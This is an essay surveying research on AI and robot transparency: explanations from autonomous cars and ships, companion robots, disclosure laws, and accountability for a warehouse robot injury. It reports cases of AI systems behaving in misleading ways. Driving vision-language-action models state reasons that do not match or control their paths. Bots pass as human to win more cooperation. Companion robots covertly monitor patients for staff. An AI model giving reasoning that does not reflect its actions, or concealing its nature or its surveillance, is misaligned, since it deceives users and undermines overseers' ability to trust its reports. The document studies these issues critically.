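A passenger could be given the cause of the taxi's braking, that a ball appeared, or its purpose, to avoid hitting a child who might be chasing the ball. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, studied which kinds of explanation people prefer. They made 14 short animations of driving, including one in which a car brakes sharply for a ball and a child then emerges from behind a truck.

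In the first part of the study, 54 people each watched seven animations and explained what a blue car had done. For each animation, they had to say why the car had acted as it did to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the explanations.

The raters thought the explanations answering the question about goals were significantly better than those about changes to the scene. The more an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals or intentions, the higher they rated its quality and the more it helped them judge when to trust the car. It made little difference whether the researchers had described the blue car as self-driving or simply as a car.

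Raters did not score an explanation highly just because it mentioned a purpose. In one animation, the blue car turned right and stopped at a crossing. The best explanation by purpose, that the car had acted to obey the law and keep pedestrians safe, averaged 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" averaged only 2.06. A detailed account of how the waiting pedestrians and the sharp turn had influenced the car averaged 4.78.

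Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred counterfactual explanations, for example when a program decided whether someone had drunk too much to drive. They suggest that people treat a self-driving car more like an agent with goals than like a simple rule. Their question may also have put counterfactuals at a disadvantage, because it produced statements such as "If there were no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped", which leave out the purpose of stopping. "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit them" is also a counterfactual, but it makes the purpose obvious.

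The participants were American, and they watched from above, so they could see things a passenger would miss. They rated how satisfying the explanations were, and the study did not test whether the explanations were true of any real driving software. "To protect a child who might be chasing the ball" sounds satisfying, but it would be false if the taxi's software brakes for any object of that size and makes no prediction about children. A company could accurately say "to avoid hitting something in the road" if the braking function is designed to avoid collisions.

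### Comparing manoeuvres at sea

The crew member who supervises an autonomous ship needs to know more than a passenger does, because they have to accept its proposed manoeuvre or take control. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains its proposed route by comparing it with an alternative. The system gives each possible route a penalty for each of seven factors, including the risk of collision, breaches of the navigation rules and changes from the planned course and speed, and proposes the route with the lowest total. It then reports the factor on which the proposed route has the largest advantage over the alternative.

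| Cost (invented figures) | Proposed route | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 6 |
| Breach of the rules | 1 | 1 |
| Change of course | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |

In this example, the system would explain that the proposed route passes further from the other ship. This explanation is faithful because it uses the same numbers that determined the choice. But it leaves out that the alternative needs a much smaller change of course, which a supervisor might also want to consider.

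Four experienced officers watched four simulated encounters, two with one other vessel and two with several. They generally found the comparisons useful for understanding the system, especially in encounters with several ships, but their answers suggest that reading the explanations could slow them down. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Jose and colleagues therefore suggest that supervisors could ask for an explanation when they want one.

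In one encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four officers rejected the system's proposal. They wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that would break one of the navigation rules. An officer can understand a system's reasons and still disagree with them, so the rejections don't mean that the explanation failed. But the study didn't compare decisions made with and without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations improved the officers' decisions. The officers could also pause and rewind the video, and the system had perfect information about the other ships. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may explain some of the enthusiasm.

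### Do the car's words influence its path?

The ship's explanation comes directly from the costs that determined its route. Many newer driving systems have no such list of costs and use a language model to generate explanations instead. There are two main ways to build such a system.

In the first, a separate language model explains what the car has already done. Braoui and colleagues built a prototype in which a neural network controls a simulated car's speed using eight inputs, including its current speed, the distance to the car in front and the colour of the next traffic light. One language model checks whether the car's action conflicts with the passenger's request to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop. If it does, another writes an explanation. This explanation can be a well-informed guess, because the model receives information about the situation, but it cannot have influenced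 the action, which had already happened.

The second way is to use a *vision-language-action model*, which writes about the scene before it chooses a path. It receives camera images, the car's recent movements and usually a navigation instruction. In the notation of Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, these inputs are *x*, and the model produces some text *c* followed by a path *a*:

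*c* ~ *p*(*c* | *x*), then *a* ~ *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*)

The path can depend on both the text and the original inputs. A model could therefore write "Slow down for the pedestrian" and then choose its path from the images alone. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the images can influence the path only through the text. This would guarantee that the text affected the path, but one sentence can hardly contain the exact position of every car and kerb, so a model that relied on the text alone would probably drive badly.

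Manalu and colleagues tested four models that connect their words to the vehicle's path in different ways. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues with a series of codes for physical movements. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 each write one sentence, and a second network generates the path using information from the language model. ORION's language model passes a numerical summary to a separate planner, which does not receive the words.

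The researchers kept the images the same and changed each model's text before the model produced a path. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless dots, or changed the decision it contained, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Since any change of wording might affect the path slightly, they also measured the effect of paraphrasing the original text and subtracted it. For scale, they compared the results with the effect of blanking the cameras.

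| Model | Effect of deleting the text, relative to blanking the cameras | Effect of rewriting the decision, relative to blanking the cameras | Cases where the path matched the stated left or right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 |
| ORION | 7% | None | Too few to judge |

The first three models were tested on the same recorded scenes, and ORION on a different set. AutoVLA and ORION generally reacted more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 reacted consistently to changes in meaning, but even its largest reaction was only a fifth as strong as its reaction to losing the cameras. That comparison is demanding because a car without cameras has lost almost everything it needs. Rewriting the decision still moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path about two metres more,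 on average, than paraphrasing it did, which could easily matter on a real road.

The last column instead measures how often each model's path matched its stated direction. AutoVLA's path usually did, although changing its words had a limited effect on the path. The images probably led to both the words and the path. The two Alpamayo models matched their stated direction about as often as a coin toss would. Some mismatches may arise because the researchers judged direction by the side on which the path ended. A car that moved slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend could count as having gone right. The measure also leaves out braking, so the models' statements about slowing down might be more reliable.

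These results are similar to those for language models that explain their answers, but driving allows a further test. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the object that a model had given as its reason, then ran the model again. They tested three of the four models this way, with 104 to 164 objects per model. None of the new texts treated the erased object as still present, so the texts did depend on what the cameras showed. But the path did not always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The truck was therefore not the reason for that path. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

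Other evidence suggests that models can talk well about driving without driving well, and vice versa. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 7,285 questions about what was affecting a car's behaviour. For example, a green light might be the reason the car was moving, while a parked van nearby had nothing to do with it. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. The models' scores on the questions were almost unrelated to how closely their paths matched those of the real cars. The model with the most accurate paths came seventh on the questions.

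This comparison shows that a good score on one task does not predict a good score on the other, but it does not show whether a particular model's written reasoning affects its path. Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with contradictory instructions, and its path did not change. They tested only one scene, so this result is compatible with the larger experiment, in which the same model's reasoning had some influence on average.

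Manalu and colleagues hold that a good explanation must influence the vehicle's path. That influence would be useful because engineers could then correct the driving by correcting the reasoning. But an explanation, such as the words "obstacle detected" in a robot's log, can be faithful without having caused anything.

If engineers erase the ball from the recorded images and the taxi still brakes, the explanation "Braking for a ball" was probably false or incomplete. If they leave the ball in the images and change only the words of the explanation, and the taxi still brakes, the words did not control the braking. They may still have correctly identified its cause.

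## When does transparency work against a robot's purpose?

In 2010, two British research councils invited people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss how robots should enter everyday life. The group wrote five principles, usually called the EPSRC principles after one of the councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Under the fourth, a robot's "machine nature should be transparent", and designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users.

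In *Principles of Robotics* (2016), Boden, Bryson and colleagues accept that some robots will seem alive. They note that a robot toy can comfort someone who is unable to care for a pet, and that it is sometimes desirable for a robot to give the impression of real intelligence. They worry that once an owner becomes attached to a robot, the manufacturer could claim it has needs or desires that the owner or the family would have to pay for. They want anyone who owns or meets a robot to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is. They suggest providing this information through a barcode on the robot or a public database.

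This lets people look without constantly reminding them. A furry robot with a label under its collar could comply and still seem alive to the person stroking it. Boden and colleagues say this principle was the hardest to express clearly, but Bryson (2016) reports in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the academics were strikingly unanimous about the danger behind it. They thought the greatest moral hazard was robots' charisma, together with people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines. The principles are guidance rather than law, though a British standard on the ethical design of robots incorporates them.

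### Could understanding a companion spoil it?

Wortham and Theodorou (2017), in *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, asked whether the fourth principle could make some robots less useful. By transparency they meant access to a robot's internal state and decision-making, which is much more than a label. In a factory, this access causes no conflict, because the designer and the user both want the robot to complete its task. A companion robot is different, and their argument about it has four steps:

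1. The benefit of a companion robot depends partly on how far its user sees it as an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions of its own.
2. People value attention from such an agent because it has its own interests and treats them as important to those interests. A machine that exists only to keep them company offers no such compliment.
3. Someone who understands how the robot works may find it less intelligent, and so see it as less of an agent.
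4. That person would then get less out of its company, so transparency would have made the robot less useful.

Wortham and Theodorou called this "merely hypothesis". They expected that a robot could be both transparent and emotionally engaging, and they planned experiments to find out. As a possible counterexample, they mentioned that a television on in the corner can feel like company even though everyone knows it has no agency.

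The television is a problem for the first two steps because it suggests that a companion doesn't need to seem like an agent. The third step also confuses knowing that a robot is a machine with understanding its software. Someone can know the first without understanding the second, just as most people know that a film is fiction without knowing how the crew made it. The argument is about what happens when people understand the mechanism, and Wortham and Theodorou had a robot they could test this on.

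### A robot that displays its plan

The robot, R5, is a small tracked vehicle that searches for people. It has six possible goals, called "drives", ranked by priority. One makes it reverse away from a nearby obstacle. Another makes it flash coloured lights when it detects body heat, to encourage the person to keep moving so that it can confirm the detection. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) connected the robot to a screen that showed the drives as a diagram and highlighted whichever was active.

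In one experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and about half of them also saw the diagram. In the other, 55 adults watched the real robot at a science centre in Bristol, with the screen switched on for some and off for others. Everyone then answered questions about what the robot was doing and why. A researcher scored the answers without knowing which group each person was in.

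| | Video only | Video and diagram | Real robot only | Real robot and diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of understanding (out of 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said it was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (out of 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The diagram greatly improved people's understanding in both experiments. People who saw it with the video were also more likely to say that the robot was thinking, although this result only just reached statistical significance. The difference for the real robot was smaller and could easily be due to chance. The third step of the argument implies that the diagram should instead have made the robot seem less of an agent, and the researchers had expected people to describe it in less human terms. Ratings of intelligence hardly changed. At the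 science centre, 12 people who saw the diagram said they felt happy and 10 felt excited, compared with five each among those who did not see it, but the overall increase in emotion was not statistically significant.

Wortham and colleagues suggest that people think moving around a room is easy and were surprised by how much planning it took. The diagram's wording may also have contributed. Its labels included "Sleep" and "Detect Human", which nearly give away the right answers, and a machine that sleeps sounds a little like an animal. A diagram of voltages would have been just as accurate and might have had the opposite effect.

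Many people still misunderstood the robot after seeing the diagram. One person with a science or technology degree thought it might be mapping the area and preparing to throw something into a bucket. Wortham's doctoral thesis *Using Other Minds* (2018) reports that accuracy did not exceed 59 per cent in any of the experiments. When the robot described its activity aloud, people who saw it on video became much more confident that they understood it, and Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones. A simple bee-like cover made the robot seem more intelligent and likeable but drew attention away from the diagram.

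*Using Theory of Mind in Explanations for Fostering Transparency in HRI* describes an experiment with two simulated robots playing a board game. People found the robot that explained its moves more human-like than the one that only announced them.

These results are evidence against the claim that seeing how a robot works makes it seem less of an agent. We can learn little from them about whether it makes the robot worse company, because the people in Bristol had not come for companionship and watched R5 for only a few minutes. A lonely person who has talked to a robot every evening for a year has much more to lose from seeing how it works.

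### What a robot could disclose

The word "transparency" covers several disclosures that carry different risks. A care robot in someone's home could disclose at least four things.

| What the person learns | Example | What the disclosure might cost |
|---|---|---|
| That it is a machine | It has no feelings and does not miss anyone | Closeness, or willingness to cooperate |
| That it monitors them | It tells a nurse about missed meals | Information, if they object or switch it off |
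| What it can and cannot do | It can give reminders but cannot call an ambulance | An easy, natural conversation |
| Why it just acted | It moved closer because it had not heard the answer | Time and attention |

Only the first of these could spoil a companion robot in the way Wortham and Theodorou describe, and the best evidence on it comes from studies of children.

### Children and a robot without feelings

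van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, had 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine play with a small humanoid robot for about 12 minutes. The robot told a story, danced and mimed sports for the child to guess. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. Half of the children heard how the robot differed from a person, for example that someone had put the story into its computer beforehand. The others heard unrelated facts, such as that fairy tales often contain dragons. The robot said the same things to both groups.

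Children who learned about the robot's limitations saw it as less alive, less human-like and less similar to themselves. They also trusted it less, but felt just as close to it. In *Transparent robots* (2023), a larger experiment with 276 children aged eight to ten, the robot told half of them that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Those children both trusted the robot less and felt less close to it, and the children's tendency to see the robot as human-like helped to explain both effects. This closely matches what Wortham and Theodorou predicted.

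Earlier studies had found no such loss. Van Straten and colleagues cite one in which children learned how a robot worked after playing with it and still felt it was a companion, and another in which children attributed feelings and free will to a robot after seeing someone program it. They suggest that children readily believe both that people build robots and that robots have minds. Telling a child that a robot is a machine contradicts neither belief, but saying that it has no feelings contradicts the second. If they are right, the disclosure most likely to damage a relationship is that the robot doesn't care about its user, as we would expect from the second step of the argument.

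A fall in trust isn't necessarily bad. Wortham and Theodorou suggest that trusting a robot the right amount may matter more than trusting it a lot. A child who stops believing that a robot will keep a secret has learned something useful if the robot sends recordings to its manufacturer. Both experiments also measured feelings after a single meeting, not whether the robot did the children any good.

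Adults can benefit from a chatbot they know is software. In a trial that Heinz and others published in 2025, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders either used a therapy chatbot called Therabot or went on a waiting list. Those who used Therabot knew it was software and still improved more. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, and the trial could not show whether people would have improved further if they had believed Therabot was human. Yin, Jia and Wakslak found in 2024 that messages written by AI made people feel more "heard" than messages written by people, but that knowing a message came from AI reduced the effect. So disclosure may reduce the benefit without eliminating it.

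### Bots that pass as human

The clearest measurement of the harm disclosure can do comes from *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse.

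About half of the participants played with another person and half with a bot. The bot was programmed to reward cooperation, tentatively forgive lapses and punish prolonged refusal to cooperate. The researchers told roughly half of each group the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and lied to the rest. This let them separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of what participants believed about the partner.

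Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than real people did, mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game while the bots kept it steady. But participants cooperated about ten percentage points less with any partner they believed to be a bot, even if it was a person, and this was enough to cancel the bots' advantage. The drop was not significant in the first round but appeared in the second, and it persisted over 50 rounds. The researchers told another 190 people that players tend to do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made essentially no difference.

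The word "bot" was enough to make these participants cooperate less. They couldn't see how the program worked, so the experiment doesn't show that understanding a machine makes people cooperate less. The experiment also involved no robot and no conversation, and people in 2019 had much less experience of talking to AI than they do now, so the effect may have changed. It could even reverse for some tasks. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that customers may find it easier to give negative feedback to a bot because they don't have to worry about embarrassing it.

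Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues hold that the people who deal with a bot must decide whether it may hide what it is, because deciding for them would violate their autonomy and dignity. But a bot cannot ask for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot. People would therefore have to agree on a general policy in advance, much as orchestras adopted auditions behind a screen so that juries could not see who was playing, although a musician behind a screen does not pretend to be someone else. In Nature Middle East (2019), Mittelstadt responded to the experiment by favouring a right to know in most situations, and at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

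### The duty to disclose

EU law now largely follows Mittelstadt's approach. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, from the first interaction at the latest. The rule exempts cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, as well as some systems used against crime. A company that let a bot pass as human in negotiations with European customers would therefore break the law, even if customers cooperated more as a result.

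The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, but some states have their own:

- California has since 2019 prohibited the use of a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.
- New York has since November 2025 required AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, with reminders at least every three hours during continued use.
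- California has since January 2026 required a clear notice on companion chatbots that a reasonable person might mistake for a human. Users known to be minors must also get reminders at least every three hours by default.

These duties concern what the system is and don't require a company to explain how it works, so they would not produce the kind of understanding that Wortham and Theodorou thought might spoil a companion. The regular reminders come closer to spoiling one, because they interrupt the impression of talking to someone.

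The exception for obvious cases works well for the hospital's delivery robot, which nobody would mistake for a person. It is harder to apply to a robot pet in a dementia ward. Under the recitals to the AI Act, which guide its interpretation, providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also meant for them. But a patient may forget an explanation within minutes, and repeating it every morning could distress the patient without leaving them better informed. *Robots and Transparency* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) points out that methods which work for other users may fail for vulnerable people, and that researchers still need to find out what works for them.

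The usual objection to letting such a patient believe that the pet is alive is that people can only choose to enjoy a robot if they know what it is. A deceived patient may turn down visits from relatives to stay with the robot, or spend money on its supposed needs, without being able to weigh those losses against the comfort. The deception might seem kinder, and the comfort is real, but that doesn't answer the objection. Staff don't need to correct the patient each time he or she talks to the pet, but they can at least avoid adding to the deception by answering honestly if asked. The manufacturer can also make sure that the robot never claims to be hungry or lonely.

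### Companions that watch

Wortham and Theodorou illustrate the conflict between transparency and purpose with a robot that serves as a patient's companion while medical staff use it as a tool to covertly monitor the patient's health. A patient who learned about the monitoring might behave differently in front of the robot or switch it off.

This is a real drawback for the staff, but it is unrelated to whether the robot seems alive. The patient and the hospital want different things, and secrecy would let the hospital get its way without having to persuade the patient. Boden and colleagues discuss a very similar robot, which collects information about a vulnerable person around the clock and sends it to a hospital. They accept that this may be useful but say designers must balance it against the person's right to privacy and to control their own life, including by refusing treatment. They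 suggest keeping the data for a limited time and fitting an off switch. A large part of the purpose of disclosure is to let people refuse, so someone who learns about the monitoring and uses the switch has not defeated that purpose.

People are also unlikely to discover the monitoring on their own. Felzmann and colleagues note that users intuitively treat robots as living things, so it may not occur to them that a robot is collecting and analysing their data. A friendly appearance can hide surveillance even when nobody intends it to. Whether or not the processing relies on consent, the GDPR requires whoever controls the data to tell people in clear and plain language what they collect, why, and how long they will keep it. The AI Act also requires organisations that use emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them, with some exceptions for law enforcement.

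Felzmann and colleagues consider it ethically insufficient to give users a long list of terms and conditions with a box to tick, because the list often omits or obscures what users most want to know. It would be better for the robot to say, "I tell your nurse if you miss a meal." A patient who accepts the monitoring after being told this may even find it reassuring.

### When people draw the wrong conclusions from true statements

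Kerstin Fischer raised a different objection in 2018, at a workshop on explainable robots. Felzmann and colleagues summarise three reasons Fischer gave for thinking that transparency is not always desirable:

- It can destroy the illusion that robots are similar to humans, which helps people to interact with them smoothly.
- If people learn that a robot has an advanced ability, they assume that it also has the simpler abilities that a person would need for it.
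- If people learn about a robot's simple abilities, they draw unwanted conclusions about what else it can do.

Felzmann and colleagues apply the first reason to assistive robots. Someone who needs help dressing may find it easiest to talk to a robot as they would to a carer. If the robot keeps explaining how it processes speech, they may start to choose their words carefully and find the task harder.

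The other two reasons concern mistakes rather than illusions. If a robot truthfully tells a woman that it can discuss her medicines, she may hold up a bottle and ask whether it is the right one. She would reasonably expect a person who could discuss her medicines to be able to read the label, but expecting this of the robot is dangerous because it might have no way to read it.

This is a good argument against giving people isolated facts about a robot, but it supports telling them more about the robot's limits. Adding "I can't see which bottle you are holding" would prevent the mistake. Designers can't list every limit, but they can test the robot with people, find the mistakes they commonly make, and mention the limits that lead to them.

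*What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) compared a robot that did not communicate its capabilities with versions that did, either proactively or reactively, and concluded that communicating them led to more natural conversations. People who don't know what a robot understands have to guess, and each wrong guess interrupts the conversation. In *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots for mental wellbeing, community members asked for more openness about what such robots can do and how people develop them. They also worried that people might rely too much on human-like robots. Their requests for openness don't show how they would have reacted to a particular robot's disclosures.

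### Explanations that interrupt the work

Explaining a robot's actions rarely threatens its purpose, but leaving people uninformed often does. In Kim and Hinds's study of a hospital robot, staff sometimes mistook its correct behaviour for an error. But explanations take time to read or hear, and detailed ones made some passengers in automated cars uneasy.

Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, tested explanations on 82 people who carried out a virtual military mission with a robot. The robot left the route they had learned in training. For half of them, it gave regular updates that included what it was doing and why. Trust fell when the robot changed route without explaining why, but stayed stable when it did explain. The explanations did not make people feel they had more work to do.

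Stable trust was a good result if the robot had a good reason to change its route. Kox and colleagues want trust to match a robot's reliability, because people who trust it too little waste effort watching it and those who trust it too much may overlook danger. By that standard, an explanation that preserved trust in a robot with a faulty map would do harm. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) calls transparency a double-edged sword because it can lead to too much trust and too much information.

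Kox and colleagues also argue against showing people everything a robot does. People delegate tasks to save time and effort, and they save neither if they have to follow every step. Felzmann and colleagues describe a proposal by Huang and others to show users only how a robot behaves in critical situations, where the choice of action matters most. For the delivery robot, that might mean showing new staff what it does when someone steps in front of it, but not how it travels along an empty corridor.

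Telling users what a robot thinks they are trying to do seems to be particularly useful. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied robots that share control with a user and have to infer the user's goal. If a man steers a robotic arm towards a table with a cup and a spoon on it, the robot guesses which he wants and helps him to reach it. When it guesses wrong, he and the robot steer the arm towards different objects. In tests with 25 people on two tasks, feedback about the robot's guess made its goal match the user's more often and reduced the number of corrections. People preferred to see this feedback rather than hear it, and how much detail they wanted depended on how complex the task was.

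### Movements that reveal a robot's intentions

A robot can also show what it is about to do by the way it moves, without people having to read or listen to anything. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) distinguishes *predictable* movement, which is what people expect when they already know the robot's goal, from *legible* movement, which is distinctive enough for them to work out the goal while the robot is still moving. The two can conflict because people usually expect a robot to take the direct route, and direct routes to neighbouring places look much the same at the start.

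Suppose the delivery robot is crossing a hospital lobby towards two lifts 10 metres ahead, one a metre to the left of its starting line and the other a metre to the right. It is going to the right-hand lift, and a nurse standing by the lifts wants to know which one to keep clear.

| Route to the right-hand lift | How far right the robot is after the first 3 metres forward | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
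| Straight to the lift | 0.3 m | 10.05 m |
| Into line with the lift first, then straight ahead | 1 m | 10.16 m |
| Wide to the right, then back to the lift | 2 m | 10.68 m |

On the direct route, the robot is only 30 centimetres off centre after three metres, and the nurse may not notice. Getting into line with the lift first makes the robot's goal much clearer and adds 11 centimetres to the route, about 1 per cent. Swinging wide adds about 6 per cent and may be worse, since a nurse who sees the robot two metres to the right could think it is heading for a door in the side wall.

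The loss of efficiency therefore depends on how much the robot exaggerates, and in this example a small exaggeration achieves most of the benefit. The loss could be greater for a robot arm that makes thousands of identical movements a day behind a fence, where there is nobody to inform. A narrow corridor might leave no room to exaggerate. But distance is a poor measure of efficiency when people are nearby. At one metre per second, the slightly longer route takes the robot about a tenth of a second more. If the nurse steps in front of the wrong lift because the robot's goal was unclear, the robot will lose far more time waiting for the nurse to move.

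## Can a system be held to account without an explanation of each decision?

Courts, regulators and employers sometimes have to hold people accountable for a machine's behaviour when nobody can explain why a learned model produced a particular output. A hypothetical accident shows to what extent they can do this.

A robot carries racks of stock around a warehouse. A learned model uses camera images to estimate how likely it is that a person is ahead, and the robot brakes if the estimate passes 50 per cent. A worker crouches in an aisle to pick up a box. The estimate stays below 10 per cent until the robot is one metre from her, then jumps to 80. The robot brakes, but too late, and breaks her ankle. Three records survive:

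- The robot's log gives its speed when it began to brake as 1.6 metres per second.
- The settings file shows that a shift manager had raised the speed limit to 1.6 a week earlier. The manufacturer had approved the robot for speeds up to 1.2.
- The manufacturer's test reports cover 2,000 runs with people who stood or walked, and none with anyone crouching.

### Who is to blame, and who has to pay?

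*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, separates two questions that people often treat as one when discussing accountability: who is to blame when an AI system causes harm, and who has to compensate the victim. The paper argues that the two questions require different information and that neither answer follows from the other.

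In many countries, workers' compensation would cover the worker's medical costs and lost wages without proof of fault. She would need to show that she was hurt at work and what the injury cost her, so nobody would have to examine the model. If she claimed against the manufacturer instead, she would usually have to show that a defect in the robot caused her injury, which is much harder if nobody knows why the model failed to detect her.

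*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a theory by Malle and others in which blame for an unintended harm depends on whether a person had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. An investigator would therefore ask whether the manager knew about the approved maximum, and whether the manufacturer should have expected warehouse workers to crouch. The employer may owe the worker money even if nobody there did anything wrong, and a manager who deserves blame may not personally owe her anything.

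People's intuitions about blame are unreliable. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made a mistake, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Blame may also fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control, a pattern that the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". In the warehouse, that person is the shift manager, whose name is in the settings file. The file would not name a director who set delivery targets that nobody could meet at 1.2 metres per second.

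### Records of what people decided

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody decided that it was fit for a purpose and should be able to give their reasons. Kroll would have policy require organisations to disclose their assumptions, their choices and their grounds for thinking a system adequate, instead of explaining each thing it does. Kroll considers it malpractice for an organisation to deploy a system without such grounds. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but they still face punishment if their care falls below an accepted standard.

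Kroll also doubts that explaining individual decisions would achieve much. A lender's model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay their loans. A reviewer should reject such a model before anyone uses it, because nice clothes do not make a person creditworthy. Telling each applicant that their clothes counted against them would be a poor substitute for that review.

This approach requires linking the goals of those who govern a system to records of how people built it and what it did. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) calls this "traceability". *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) adds that explanations of models can divert attention from the organisation's procedures. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, note that complete causal accounts are also rare for aircraft and drugs, yet people still take responsibility for decisions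 about design, deployment and governance.

A current lawsuit against the US health insurer UnitedHealth shows which records can matter. The company used a system called nH Predict in decisions about how long to pay for patients' rehabilitation and nursing care. According to *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, a Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital treatment more than doubled after the system came into use. In March 2026, a federal court ordered the company to hand over policies, training materials, employee performance records and details of its internal AI review board. These could show whether managers pressed staff to follow the system's predictions, even if nobody can explain the prediction for a particular patient. But UnitedHealth had fought disclosure for years, and a patient without a lawyer would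 probably never have seen the documents.

In the warehouse, the records settle some questions and leave others open.

| Question | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Was the robot going too fast? | Yes. It was travelling at 1.6 metres per second, above the approved 1.2. |
| Would it have stopped in time at the approved speed? | Yes, if it had begun to brake at the same point. |
| Did the manufacturer test it with crouching people? | No. |
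| Why did the model miss her until the last metre? | They do not show this. It could have been her posture, her clothing or the light. |
| Would tests with crouching people have prevented the accident? | They do not show this either, because it depends on why the model missed her. |
| Was 1.2 metres per second safe enough? | They show who approved it, but not whether the risk was acceptable. |

The second answer takes only simple arithmetic. If the robot slows by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 1.28 metres to stop from 1.6 metres per second but only 0.72 metres from 1.2 metres per second, and it had one metre. The case against the manager is therefore fairly strong without any explanation of the model, provided the manager knew about the limit or should have.

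The manufacturer's tests had an obvious gap, but that gap may not have caused the injury, which weakens the case against the manufacturer. If glare from a roof light hid the worker, the robot might have passed every test with crouching people and still hit her. Showing whether the gap caused the injury requires an explanation of this one decision. Engineers could look for that explanation by replaying the camera images with the glare removed, or by staging the scene with a dummy that crouches and then stands.

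*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) objects more generally that linked records do not show whether the reason for a decision is good. One standard definition of traceability refers to how far each part of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". The warehouse's files could connect the 50 per cent threshold to a written requirement, a test and a manager's signature, and the threshold could still be reckless. This does not refute Kroll, who wants people to scrutinise the reasons as well as record them, but it means that a company with complete files may not have met the standard.

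### Proven reliability

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, they had evidence that the drug helped. Some medical ethicists conclude that the same standard should apply to AI, and that where people understand little about the underlying causes, careful tests of whether a system works matter more than an account of how it works.

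Medical explanations have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because a theory of the disease implied that this would make a recurrence less likely. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. By this argument, a hospital that rejects an accurate system for a less accurate one that people can interpret puts patients at risk to gain a feeling of understanding. It also implies that regulators should approve each system for specific tasks, as they approve drugs for specific conditions, after trials against existing care.

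A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia is a hard case for this position. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which improved their chances. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

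Defenders of reliability reply that the network correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that a hospital should validate a system for the decision it plans to make. That is correct, but somebody has to think of the problem before they can test for it, and the problem is hard to miss when a model visibly lowers the risk score for asthma.

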